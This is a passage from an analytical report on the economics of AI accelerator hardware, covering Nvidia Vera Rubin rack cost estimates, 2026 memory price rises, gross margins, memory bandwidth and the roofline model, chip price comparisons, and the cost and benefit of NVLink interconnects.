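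Tom's Hardware's explanation fits the numbers best. Bernstein lists $0.80 million for LPDDR5X and $1.28 million for storage. Without HBM, that totals $2.08 million, close to Morgan Stanley's $2.0 million. If the explanation is right, the GPU price includes HBM, and Bernstein's separate line for it accounts for most of the gap between the two totals.

Morgan Stanley assumes that Nvidia will buy the CPU memory and resell it to cloud companies. If the cloud companies bought the modules themselves, the rack's price would fall from $7.8 million to about $6.7 million, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell!* (2026). Assuming the lower price excludes the modules completely, they account for about $1.1 million of the memory line. The remaining $0.9 million is about the cost of the flash and far more than HBM cost in 2026.

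This isn't conclusive, because the $6.7 million might still include the modules at the price Nvidia pays for them. The CPU memory would then sell for about $1.6 million, leaving only $0.4 million, which is closer to the cost of the HBM. If the line does include HBM, Morgan Stanley may have counted it twice too, but at 2026 prices the error would be only about 4% of the rack's price.

The bank seems to count one small item twice. Its $20,340 for chip substrates, the bases that chips sit on, covers parts already inside the GPUs, CPUs and networking chips listed on other lines.

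### Memory prices since May

Most of the year's rise in memory prices came after the first quarter. HBM and LPDDR5X are types of DRAM, computers' working memory, and large buyers negotiate DRAM contract prices every quarter. These prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to figures from the market-research firm TrendForce in ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. Together, the two increases brought prices to about 2.5 times their first-quarter level.

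TrendForce expects memory prices to rise less in the fourth quarter, by 10 to 15% for conventional DRAM and 15 to 20% for flash (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). In its review of the third quarter, it kept the forecast for conventional DRAM and predicted a rise of 15 to 20% for DRAM including HBM (udn, *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*). Conventional DRAM would then end the year at nearly three times its first-quarter price. Flash prices have been rising for longer. Bernstein found that flash cost about 11 times as much in May 2026 as at its low point in April 2023.

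Tom's Hardware cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia paid $8 a gigabyte for LPDDR5X in the first quarter, or about $430,000 for 54 terabytes. If Nvidia's price had followed the wider DRAM market, the same memory would have cost about $1.1 million by the third quarter. Nvidia may well have paid less, since long-term agreements with price caps cover nearly half of DRAM purchases. Still, Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million estimate dates from May, so it may be too low for a rack ordered at current prices.

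TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising in 2027, but more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported forecast quarterly increases of 5 to 10% in the first quarter, 3 to 8% in the second and no more than 5% in each of the last two. Together, these imply a rise of 8 to 31% over the year.

TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, which is $24 to $44 per gigabyte, or about $0.5 to $0.9 million per rack. Bernstein's $53 per gigabyte is above that range and now looks too high, but TrendForce also expects a large increase from $16.60.

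HBM prices will probably rise. DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs, sold for $12 to $16 a gigabyte under contract in May, according to Tom's Hardware. HBM4 cost barely more, though it is much harder to make. Chu and colleagues attributed the shrinking gap to long-term contracts, which hold HBM prices steadier. Once those contracts expire, memory makers will have little reason to keep selling HBM so cheaply.

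Nvidia may respond by using less memory. ITHome reported that the company is considering HBM stacks with 8 layers instead of 12 for Rubin Ultra. Each GPU would have a third less memory, so the same supply of memory chips would be enough for 50% more GPUs. The shorter stacks would cost 10 to 20% more per gigabit in 2027, so the memory cost per GPU would fall by only 20 to 27%.

TrendForce's forecast of memory's share of capital spending deserves some caution. Its *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Both shares are higher than memory's share of a Vera Rubin rack, even in Bernstein's breakdown, although capital spending also pays for buildings. Ordinary servers and storage systems could explain some of the difference. But TrendForce also expects total capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027,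 so spending on everything except memory would have to fall by about 9%. That seems unlikely in the year when cloud companies are due to receive most of their Vera Rubin racks.

### From production cost to selling price

Gross margin is the share of a product's price that remains after the seller pays for its production. If the production cost and the margin are known, the price follows:

price = cost / (1 − gross margin)

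At a 75% margin, the price is four times the production cost, and at an 80% margin it is five times. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to produce, so these margins give prices of $25,600 and $32,000. Including the uncertainty in the production cost widens the range to between $22,800 and $36,500.

Epoch AI considers this a less credible way to find a price than working from Nvidia's revenue, mainly because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on a particular chip. Nvidia publishes margins for the company as a whole. Observer reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, down from 75% in the previous quarter. Nvidia linked the dip to the early Rubin rollout and expects 71 to 72% in the next quarter as Rubin shipments grow.

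Small changes in the margin have a large effect on the selling price. A chip that costs $6,400 to make would sell for about $25,400 at a margin of 74.8%, but about $22,500 at 71.5%.

The formula also works in reverse. At a 75% margin, a $55,000 Rubin GPU would cost Nvidia $13,750 to make. Its HBM would cost about $4,800 at $16.60 a gigabyte and about $15,300 at $53, an increase of roughly $10,500 per GPU. The effect on the price of a rack depends on what Nvidia does with that increase:

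| Nvidia's response to $53 HBM | Price per GPU | Gross margin on the GPU | Added to the rack price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price the same | $55,000 | 56% | nothing |
| Passes on only the added cost | $65,500 | 63% | $0.75 million |
| Keeps its 75% margin | $97,000 | 75% | $3.0 million |

Bernstein's $9.1 million figure includes the HBM at cost, without any margin that Nvidia might charge on the increase. If Nvidia charged its usual margin, the rack would cost far more.

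Memory was already the largest component cost of AI chips before the 2026 price rises. Epoch AI estimated total spending on each type of part by multiplying the cost of each chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon by the number produced. It found that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Packaging fell from 19% to 15%, and the processor silicon stayed at 13 to 14%. Even at the least favourable extremes of Epoch AI's cost estimates, memory made up more than half of the total at the end of 2025.

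Epoch AI adds up these costs part by part. For the processor, it divides the price of a silicon wafer, about $17,500 for the generation that Blackwell uses, by the number of working processors that a wafer yields. For the memory, it multiplies the gigabytes on the chip by the price per gigabyte. It then adds packaging, smaller parts, and an allowance for failed packages, which the manufacturer must scrap along with the memory already attached to them. The estimate covers only the finished chip, not the rest of the rack.

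Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* estimates that one Vera Rubin Superchip board costs $38,902 to produce, including $24,297 of memory. The estimate is rough and its origin is unclear. The memory figure includes the HBM of only one of the two GPUs. Adding the other GPU's HBM brings the board's cost to about $43,800, two-thirds of it memory.

### Who earns what

Nvidia earns most of the money spent on a Vera Rubin rack. Morgan Stanley puts Nvidia's GPUs, CPUs and networking chips at $4.86 million, or 62% of the price. At the company's overall margin of 71 to 75%, these would bring in a gross profit of about $3.5 million. Morgan Stanley also assumes that Nvidia will resell the CPU memory at a 70% margin. If the memory sells for $1.1 million, that adds almost $0.8 million, for a total gross profit of about $4.3 million per rack, or 55% of its price.

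Cloud companies have an incentive to buy the memory modules directly, because going through Nvidia doesn't make the memory chips or the scarce modules any cheaper. They can also avoid buying some of Nvidia's networking hardware. Chu and colleagues expect most hyperscalers to replace the BlueField-4, a processor that handles a tray's network traffic, with a module of their own or a cheaper Nvidia network card.

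Memory makers earn money from both the HBM they sell to Nvidia and the rack's other memory. Total DRAM sales, including memory for PCs and phones, came to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to udn, compared with Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Samsung sold $72.8 billion of DRAM, SK hynix $55.3 billion and Micron $39.8 billion. SK hynix's sales grew fastest, by 43% in one quarter, because it charged cloud companies much more. The three don't benefit equally from Vera Rubin. In February, Chu and colleagues thought Micron was effectively out of the running to supply HBM4 for it.

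The companies that assemble the racks earn far less. Morgan Stanley estimates that an assembler, such as Hon Hai or Quanta, adds about $150,000 of value to a Vera Rubin rack, up from $108,000 for a GB300. It attributes the increase to the new rack having more modules to build and test. Investors had expected the amount to fall, because Nvidia is standardising the compute trays and, by its own account, has cut the time to assemble one from two hours to five minutes.

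The assembler's gross margin falls from 2.7% to 1.9%, since the price of the rack rises faster than the value the assembler adds. If the cloud company buys the CPU memory itself, the margin rises to 2.2%, but the assembler earns no more. An assembler also has to pay for millions of dollars of parts before it can sell a rack. Hon Hai and Quanta have therefore discussed consignment, in which the customer buys the expensive components and pays the assembler only to put them together. The assembler's invoice could then be a small fraction of $7.8 million for the same rack.

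## Why does memory bandwidth make a rack more valuable?

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which an accelerator can read its memory, sets how fast a rack can generate text. Arithmetic speed matters more for pre-training, when a model learns from a very large amount of text. A buyer who mostly runs trained models will therefore pay more for a rack with faster memory, even if its processors are no faster.

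Chip prices only loosely support the idea that memory bandwidth makes a rack more valuable. Nvidia's H20 had about a seventh of the H100's total processing performance but slightly faster memory, and it sold for a little over 40% of the H100's price. However, the H20 was Nvidia's weakened chip for China, so its price also reflects scarcity there.

### The roofline model

A chip that multiplies matrices has to read numbers from memory and do arithmetic on them. It can usually do both at once, so a step takes at least as long as the slower job:

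time ≥ max(operations / peak speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Engineers call this the roofline model because of the shape of its graph. Attainable speed rises with the amount of arithmetic per byte until it reaches the chip's peak speed, where the graph goes flat. If the chip can't do arithmetic and move data at the same time, the step takes the sum of the two times, which is at most twice the larger one.

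Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a workload performs per byte it moves. Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the intensity at which computing and moving data take equally long. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google engineers, does this calculation for the H100. The chip performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory, so the crossover is about 298 operations per byte. Workloads with a lower intensity leave the arithmetic units waiting for data.

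In a language model, intensity depends mostly on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the chip processes together, because it reads the weights once and uses them for every token. Multiplying a batch of B tokens by a large weight matrix with D rows and F columns takes 2 × B × D × F operations. The chip reads about 2 × D × F bytes, because each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the intensity is about B operations per byte. On an H100, arithmetic therefore becomes the limit once the batch has about 300 tokens.

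### Which work hits which limit

Pre-training passes that threshold easily. A batch of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, spread over 128 GPUs, gives each GPU about 16,000 tokens. Prefill, the step that reads a user's prompt, usually passes it too, because the chip can process the whole prompt at once.

During decode, when the model generates its answer, each token depends on the one before, so the chip can only produce one token at a time for each conversation. With a single user, the chip reads every weight from memory for each token but performs only about two operations per weight. An H100 would have to serve about 300 conversations at once before compute, rather than memory bandwidth, became the limit.

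Even with a large batch, memory bandwidth limits one part of decode. For each conversation, the model stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, known as the key-value cache, and reads them again for every new token. Conversations can't share this cache, so the amount read grows in proportion to the batch size. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives about one operation per byte for this part, whatever the batch size. *FengHuang* (2025) found about 100 times more bytes per operation in decode as a whole than in prefill for the model Qwen3.

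Long conversations make the problem worse. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculated that the cache of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes for one of about 128,000. Model designers have responded by shrinking the cache. In an example from *How To Scale Your Model*, a cache one-fifth the size raises theoretical output from 788 to 2,212 tokens a second with 16 conversations on eight Google TPUs.

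Reinforcement learning makes decode part of training. The model writes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing the attempts can take more chip time than learning from them. MatX, a chip start-up, puts hardware efficiency at about 70% in training and 10% in inference. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, and generating one takes about two. If a run trained once on every token it generated, generation would take about 70% of the chip time at those efficiencies. The real share could be lower, because no user is waiting for the answers and developers can generate them in large batches.

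### A 70-gigabyte model on three chips

A model with 70 billion one-byte weights that uses all of them for every token has to read 70 gigabytes per token. An H100 needs 20.9 milliseconds to do that, so it cannot produce more than about 48 tokens a second for one user, even though the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, so its limit is about 57.

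NVIDIA lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and 3.35 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's figure of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second includes operations skipped because they involve zeros, and the peak without skipping is 1,979 trillion. Tom's Hardware lists the H20 with 96 gigabytes of memory, 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth and 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400. The site's comparison understates the H100's 16-bit speed by half, so comparing the two chips at 8 bits is safer.

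The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory and 4.8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The table shows theoretical limits for the 70-gigabyte model on each chip. The last column assumes an eight-GPU server with no delays between GPUs and its memory full of conversations, each about 4,000 tokens long with a 1.3-gigabyte cache.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Bandwidth | One user, one chip | Full eight-GPU server |
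|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 57 tokens/s | 9,900 tokens/s |
| H100 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 48 tokens/s | 17,000 tokens/s |
| H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 69 tokens/s | 22,800 tokens/s |

The H20 server is faster with up to about 50 conversations. Beyond that, its slower arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and a full H100 server produces 1.7 times as much text. The H100 has 6.7 times the TPP, but that full advantage would appear only in work such as pre-training.

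Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 would halve the data read from memory and double the single-user limit on all three chips. None can do arithmetic in 4 bits, but they can read 4-bit weights and calculate in 8.

### How close real chips come

The roofline is an upper limit, and a fast chip can run well below it. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs, with one user at a time. In the main test, the L4, a small GPU with a bandwidth of 0.3 terabytes a second, reached 81% of the speed its memory bandwidth allows. The H100, with 11 times the bandwidth, reached only 27%.

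Chen attributes the gap to the time the CPU takes to launch each small program on the GPU, which slows a fast GPU more than a slow one. To test this, Chen had the GPUs record the sequence of programs and replay it without waiting for the CPU, which made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. Launch delays seem to explain part of the gap, but they can't account for all of it, because the H100 still took about three times the minimum set by its memory bandwidth. A 70-gigabyte model should come closer to that minimum because it spends longer reading memory, though Chen did not test one that large.

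Software also affects how much compressing a model speeds up decode. Compressing the weights from 16 bits to 4 should make decode about four times as fast on the L4. Chen measured a speed-up of 3.6 times with one software package, but 1.4 times or less with two others.

Memory bandwidth affects the speed for a single user less when a model is spread over many GPUs, because delays in passing messages between GPUs take up more of each step. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the speed at which an operator can serve a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) rises roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth would make each answer appear only about 26% faster.

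### What the H20 and H100 prices show

Epoch AI estimates that the H20 sold for $10,000 to $15,000 in 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025. It gives a single range for the H100 and H200, which was $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. The table uses the midpoint of each range and the H100's specifications to represent both chips.

| Chip and year | Price | Per unit of TPP | Per TB/s of bandwidth |
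|---|---|---|---|
| H20, 2024 | $12,200 | $5.15 | $3,050 |
| H100, 2024 | $28,200 | $1.78 | $8,400 |
| H20, 2025 | $11,400 | $4.81 | $2,850 |
| H100, 2025 | $25,600 | $1.62 | $7,600 |

Neither total processing performance (TPP) nor memory bandwidth alone explains chip prices. The H20 would have cost about $4,200 in 2024 if price were proportional to TPP, and $33,700, more than the H100, if price were proportional to bandwidth.

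Pricing a GPU at about $1.30 per unit of TPP plus $2,300 per terabyte a second of memory bandwidth matches the two 2024 prices exactly, but a formula with two unknowns can always fit two prices. For the GPU in a GB200 rack, the same formula gives $70,000, about twice what Epoch AI estimates Nvidia earns for it. Newer chips offer more TPP and bandwidth per dollar, so a formula based on one generation doesn't work for the next.

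The H20 was an unusual product because Nvidia disabled much of the H100's silicon to meet American limits on TPP but kept the fast memory. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported before the H20's launch that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would run language models over 20% faster than the H100. That is close to the H20's 19% advantage in bandwidth. Nvidia still had to pay for a full-sized chip and 96 gigabytes of HBM, so it could hardly have priced the H20 in proportion to its TPP.

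Chinese buyers also had few alternatives. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market* put Huawei's competing Ascend 910B at about $16,900. A server with eight H20s cost 1.4 million yuan, against about 2 million for eight H800s, an earlier version of the H100 for China with the same arithmetic speed. The H20 server therefore sold for about 70% of the price of the H800 server, although its chips had only 15% of the TPP. But the United States had banned the H800 in October 2023, so scarcity may have inflated its price too.

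The effect of scarcity on price is easier to see when the hardware is identical. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*, based on Reuters reporting, listed an eight-GPU B300 server at about $1 million in China and about $550,000 in the United States, a bigger difference than many changes in specifications would make.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Planned Latest China AI GPU Will Sell Like Hot Cakes* reported that Chinese buyers would pay about twice the price of an H20 for the B30A, a proposed chip with half the performance of Nvidia's B300. At half a B300, the B30A would have about 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, the same as the H20, but more than ten times its total processing performance (TPP). This suggests that more than ten times the processing performance at the same bandwidth was worth only about double the price to those buyers, though the figure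 comes from what they told reporters they would pay, not from a sale.

American regulators now use memory bandwidth as well as TPP to restrict chip exports. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows case-by-case approval of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, and the GPU in a GB200 rack is over both.

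### The H200's premium

The H100 and H200 should be the best pair for finding the price of memory, because their arithmetic performance is identical. But nobody outside Nvidia knows the usual price difference. Nvidia never reported their sales separately, and Epoch AI combines them. Epoch AI infers a premium of about $4,000 for the H200 from the cost of its extra memory, the same method it uses for the GB300. SemiAnalysis listed an average price of $24,000 for both chips in 2024, though Epoch AI suspects the prices matched partly because of rounding.

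If the extra cost were $4,000, a buyer would pay about $2,800 for each additional terabyte a second of bandwidth, and the $4,000 would also cover 61 gigabytes of additional capacity. That would be good value for running models. In the full-server example, the H200 produced 34% more text than the H100, while $4,000 adds 16% to the 2025 price. But the $4,000 comes from a cost estimate, so it doesn't show what buyers were willing to pay.

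Prices in China don't settle the question either. *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*, in The Standard, reported a price of about $27,000 per H200, only $1,400 above Epoch AI's 2025 average for the two chips elsewhere. When Chinese customs held up deliveries, resellers valued eight-GPU H200 servers at 50% above the official Chinese price, according to *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* in Tom's Hardware.

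### What statistical comparisons can tell

A regression could separate the value of bandwidth from that of TPP if it used the prices of many chips, sold to similar buyers at the same time, with bandwidth and TPP varying independently. The available comparisons fall well short of this, so there is no good estimate.

Epoch AI compares TPP per dollar across 24 chips. With the H100 at its 2025 price set to 1, the H20 scored 0.32, the GB200 1.76 and the GB300 2.33 in their latest quarters of sales. The study fits a trend over time and doesn't estimate what each specification adds to the price. By its figures, buyers still spent about $18 billion on H20s despite their low TPP per dollar. They evidently wanted something other than TPP, although many of them couldn't legally buy an H100.

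Rental prices offer another test, since they fall on a broader set of customers. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists median hourly prices for eight-GPU servers:

| GPU | Server rent per hour | Per TB/s of bandwidth | Per 10,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $3.76 | $0.42 | $2.35 |
| A100 | $11.00 | $0.69 | $2.75 |
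| H200 | $22.58 | $0.59 | $1.76 |
| B200 | $35.40 | $0.55 | $1.23 |
| B300 | $41.24 | $0.64 | $0.95 |

IFP's speed for the A100 appears to count skipped zeros, so the table uses half of it. Across the five chips, rent per unit of bandwidth varies by a factor of 1.6, while rent per unit of TPP varies by a factor of 2.9. That fits the idea that customers pay for bandwidth, but it is weak evidence. Bandwidth and TPP both rise with each new generation, and in a simple regression on the logarithms of these figures, either one explains about 97% of the variation in rent, so this sample can't show which of the two matters.

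IFP concludes that, per dollar, the H200 offers about as much memory bandwidth as the B300 and 70% as much 8-bit arithmetic. It estimates that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s, while for many inference jobs the two would cost about the same. Nvidia has advertised a 30-fold inference advantage for the GB200 over the H200. IFP attributes most of that advantage to a favourable choice of number format, faster links between chips and a comparison that ignores price.

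### GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin

A GB200 rack has 576 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 8 for each GPU, and the GB300 has the same. Nvidia has announced 22 terabytes a second for each Rubin GPU, or nearly 1,600 for a Vera Rubin (VR200) rack. The table combines these figures with Patel and Nishball's price for the GB200 and Morgan Stanley's for the other two, so small differences between the racks may come from the estimates.

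| Rack | Price | Bandwidth | Per TB/s | TPP at 8 bits | Per unit of TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | $3.1 million | 576 TB/s | $5,400 | 2.9 million | $1.08 |
| GB300 NVL72 | $4.0 million | 576 TB/s | $6,900 | 2.9 million | $1.39 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | $7.8 million | 1,584 TB/s | $4,900 | 10.1 million | $0.77 |

The table leaves out the GB300's extra memory, which makes room for more or longer conversations, and its speed at 4 bits, which is 50% higher than the GB200's. The GB300 therefore looks like a poor purchase on both measures. At 4 bits, its price falls to $0.93 per unit of TPP. IFP found at the end of 2025 that AI companies were not yet using 4-bit arithmetic in ways that let training benefit much from the extra speed.

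The Vera Rubin rack provides 2.75 times the GB300's bandwidth at just under twice the price. The improvement is larger if both prices leave out the memory and storage that Morgan Stanley lists separately. Bandwidth then costs about $3,700 per terabyte a second, compared with $6,300 for the GB300. At Bernstein's price of $9.1 million, the complete Vera Rubin rack would cost about $5,700 per terabyte a second, slightly more per unit of bandwidth than the GB200.

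The amount of arithmetic a dollar buys depends on the number format. In 16-bit work, a Rubin GPU has less than half its 8-bit TPP, and the rack costs $1.69 per unit of TPP, which is more than a GB200 rack costs per unit. In 8-bit work, Rubin's arithmetic has grown faster than its memory bandwidth, so each GPU needs a batch of about 400 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with about 310 on a GB200.

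## What does the link between accelerators cost, and what does it gain?

The NVLink network inside a Vera Rubin rack costs roughly half a million dollars, or about 7% of the rack's price. That total combines Morgan Stanley's figure of $144,000 for the switch chips with Bernstein's $380,000 for the backplane and related parts, and leaves out the NVLink circuits inside each GPU. By Nvidia's figures, GPUs in a 72-GPU rack train large models up to 1.6 times as fast as GPUs of the same generation in eight-GPU servers. When running models for users, the rack's advantage ranges from none to several-fold, depending on the model and how quickly each answer has to appear.

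### What the chips exchange

Engineers have several ways to split a model that is too large or too slow for one chip. In tensor parallelism, several accelerators each compute part of the same matrix multiplication, then combine their partial results. In pipeline parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next group. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The experts sit on different accelerators, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back.

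Tensor parallelism needs the fastest link. Xu and colleagues give the example of eight accelerators sharing each layer of Llama 3.1 405B and processing 8,192 tokens together. Each accelerator has to send about 470 megabytes every time they combine their results. That takes about half a millisecond over NVLink, at 900 gigabytes a second each way, and more than 9 milliseconds over a 400-gigabit network card. They do this repeatedly in each of the model's 126 layers. A group of accelerators in a pipeline passes on only 268 megabytes, once, when it finishes its layers.

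An accelerator can't finish a step until the last partial result arrives, so one slow connection delays the whole group. Software can hide some of the delay by computing on data that has already arrived, but only if the rest arrives before that work is done.

When a model generates text, the messages between accelerators are small, so the delay of each exchange matters more than bandwidth. One token's data in Llama 3.1 405B is only 33 kilobytes. Xu and colleagues calculate that if an operator wants a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds and can spend a tenth of that time on tensor-parallel exchanges, each exchange has to finish in 4 to 10 microseconds.

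Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic on the fastest link. Meta ran Llama 3.1 405B on two eight-GPU servers, with tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism between them. DeepSeek couldn't keep all the heavy traffic inside one server when it trained its mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3, because it spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. An NVL72 rack has room for all 64. *Opus* (2026), a paper on optical networks, notes that large training jobs today rarely spread experts over more than 64 GPUs.

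According to Patel and colleagues, the link inside a machine is generally eight to ten times as fast as the network between machines. In the first GB200 racks it was 18 times as fast, and the 800-gigabit network cards that followed reduced that to nine times. In June 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave announced 260 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth per Vera Rubin rack and 1.6 terabits a second of network bandwidth per GPU, which is again a ninefold gap.

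The racks that CoreWeave opened to customers in September seem to be slower than Nvidia announced. Mynavi News' *NVIDIA次世代GPU「Rubin」動作開始* (2026) lists their NVLink bandwidth as 216 terabytes a second and their memory bandwidth as 1,400, rather than the announced figure of nearly 1,600. If those figures are right, each unit of memory bandwidth costs about 13% more than the announced specifications imply.

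### Why Nvidia used copper

Nvidia could have connected the GPUs with optical fibre, which reaches much further than copper. Each end of a fibre link needs a transceiver, a module that converts electrical signals to light and back. Each GPU in a GB200 rack sends 7.2 terabits a second, so 72 GPUs would need 324 transceivers of 1.6 terabits, plus the same number at the switches. Patel and colleagues used 2024 prices and power figures to work out the cost:

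648 transceivers × 30 W = 19.4 kW

648 transceivers × $850 = $550,800

$550,800 / (1 − 0.75) = $2.2 million

The last line is what a customer would pay if Nvidia charged its usual 75% margin, about 70% of the price of a $3.1 million rack. Even at cost, the transceivers would add 18% to that price. The power figure is close to Nvidia's estimate of 20 kilowatts, about a sixth of the rack's rating. Patel and colleagues considered the newest transceivers much less reliable than copper cables.

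Each of the 5,184 copper cables that Nvidia used carries 200 gigabits a second in one direction, so a GPU needs 36 to send and 36 to receive. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli, 2026) gives their combined length as 3.2 kilometres. Some investors had put the NVLink cabling at $216,000 a rack, based on the retail price of ordinary network cables. Patel and colleagues called this estimate completely wrong. Most of the real cost is in the connectors, which have to stop signals from leaking between neighbouring wires.

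The rack is so dense because copper links only work over short distances. The two-rack version, the NVL36x2, roughly halves the load on each cabinet, to 66 kilowatts. It needs 36 NVLink switch chips instead of 18, and 162 additional cables between the racks, with built-in electronics to cover the distance. Patel and colleagues estimated that the pair draws 132 kilowatts, about 10 more than a single rack, and that its NVLink cabling costs more than twice as much. Data between the racks passes through two switches instead of one, which they expected to have no noticeable effect on training and only a slight effect on inference at extreme speeds for a single user. The NVL36x2 is therefore mainly worth its extra cost at a site that cannot support the denser rack.

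### Training in racks and in eight-GPU servers

The best published comparison of racks and servers is NVIDIA's *Performance*, which lists training speeds for the same models on GPUs of the same generation. B200 and B300 refer to the eight-GPU servers, and GB200 and GB300 refer to the corresponding racks. The speeds below are in tokens per second per GPU, and the last two columns divide the rack's speed by the server's.

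| Model | GPUs in test | GB300 rack | B300 server | GB300 / B300 | GB200 / B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 4,965 | 3,131 | 1.59 | 1.49 |
| Qwen3 235B | 256 | 6,994 | 4,865 | 1.44 | no figure |
| Nemotron 3 Super (8-bit) | 64 | 9,243 | 7,009 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64 | 19,275 | 15,114 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8 | 31,470 | 30,553 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

All five are mixture-of-experts models. The rack's advantage is largest for DeepSeek-V3, but it was slightly slower than the B200 on Qwen3 30B, which ran on only eight GPUs and so didn't need a larger domain. The GPU in a GB200 rack has an 11% higher peak speed than a B200, but this didn't put the rack ahead on Qwen3 30B, so the faster chip probably explains little of its lead on the larger models.

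For DeepSeek-V3, the racks spread the experts over 32 or 64 GPUs, while the servers kept each group of experts on eight GPUs and divided the layers into a 16-stage pipeline. However, a slower network does not always hurt performance much. B200 servers spread the experts of Nemotron 3 Super over 64 GPUs, and their 8-bit run came within 6% of the GB200 rack.

Nvidia balanced the tokens evenly among the experts in these tests. Real routing is uneven and sends bursts of traffic to popular experts, so a real job could depend more on the network. The numbers also change quickly as software improves. A later edition of Nvidia's *Performance* lists the GB300 training DeepSeek-V3 27% faster than before, but gives no new B300 figure for comparison.

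GB200 racks trained Qwen3 235B 3.4 times as fast per GPU as the older H100. That is well above the increase in ownership cost, which Patel and Nishball estimate at 1.6 times, though much of the speedup comes from the chip rather than the link.

Academic measurements also suggest that staying inside a rack helps, but the link can still limit speed there. In *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) ran the communication from training jobs on several machines, with timed pauses in place of the arithmetic. One author works at Nvidia. An eight-GPU server with older A100 chips spent less than about 10% of its time communicating, while a GB300 rack spent up to 58% in some configurations. Supercomputers spent 30 to 80% with only a few servers. When each GPU held a full copy of the model, the rack kept 80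 to 85% of its ideal speed on 32 to 64 GPUs, while some supercomputers fell below 50% on 64.

Blackwell GPUs may finish their arithmetic too quickly to hide the time spent communicating. The simulation's timed pauses probably exaggerate the problem, since a real training program took about 2.5 times as long as the simulated one in a single-server test.

Once a model's heaviest traffic fits inside the racks, adding more racks slows each GPU only slightly. NVIDIA reports that DeepSeek-V3 kept 98.5% of its speed per GPU when the job grew from 256 to 1,024 GPUs.

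### Running models for users

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* is an outside test of the same hardware, although Nvidia's engineers supplied the software set-ups. In May 2026 SemiAnalysis measured how much text each GPU produced at different speeds per user. DeepSeek R1 needs about 120 exchanges among its experts per generation step. The cost column includes SemiAnalysis's estimate that a GB200 GPU costs 13% more per hour to own than a B200.

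| Tokens per second for each user | GB200 rack, tokens/s per GPU | B200 server, tokens/s per GPU | Rack's advantage in output | Rack's advantage in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 6,778 | 3,047 | 2.23 | 1.96 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 | 3.87 |
| 175 | 826 | 429 | 1.93 | 1.70 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

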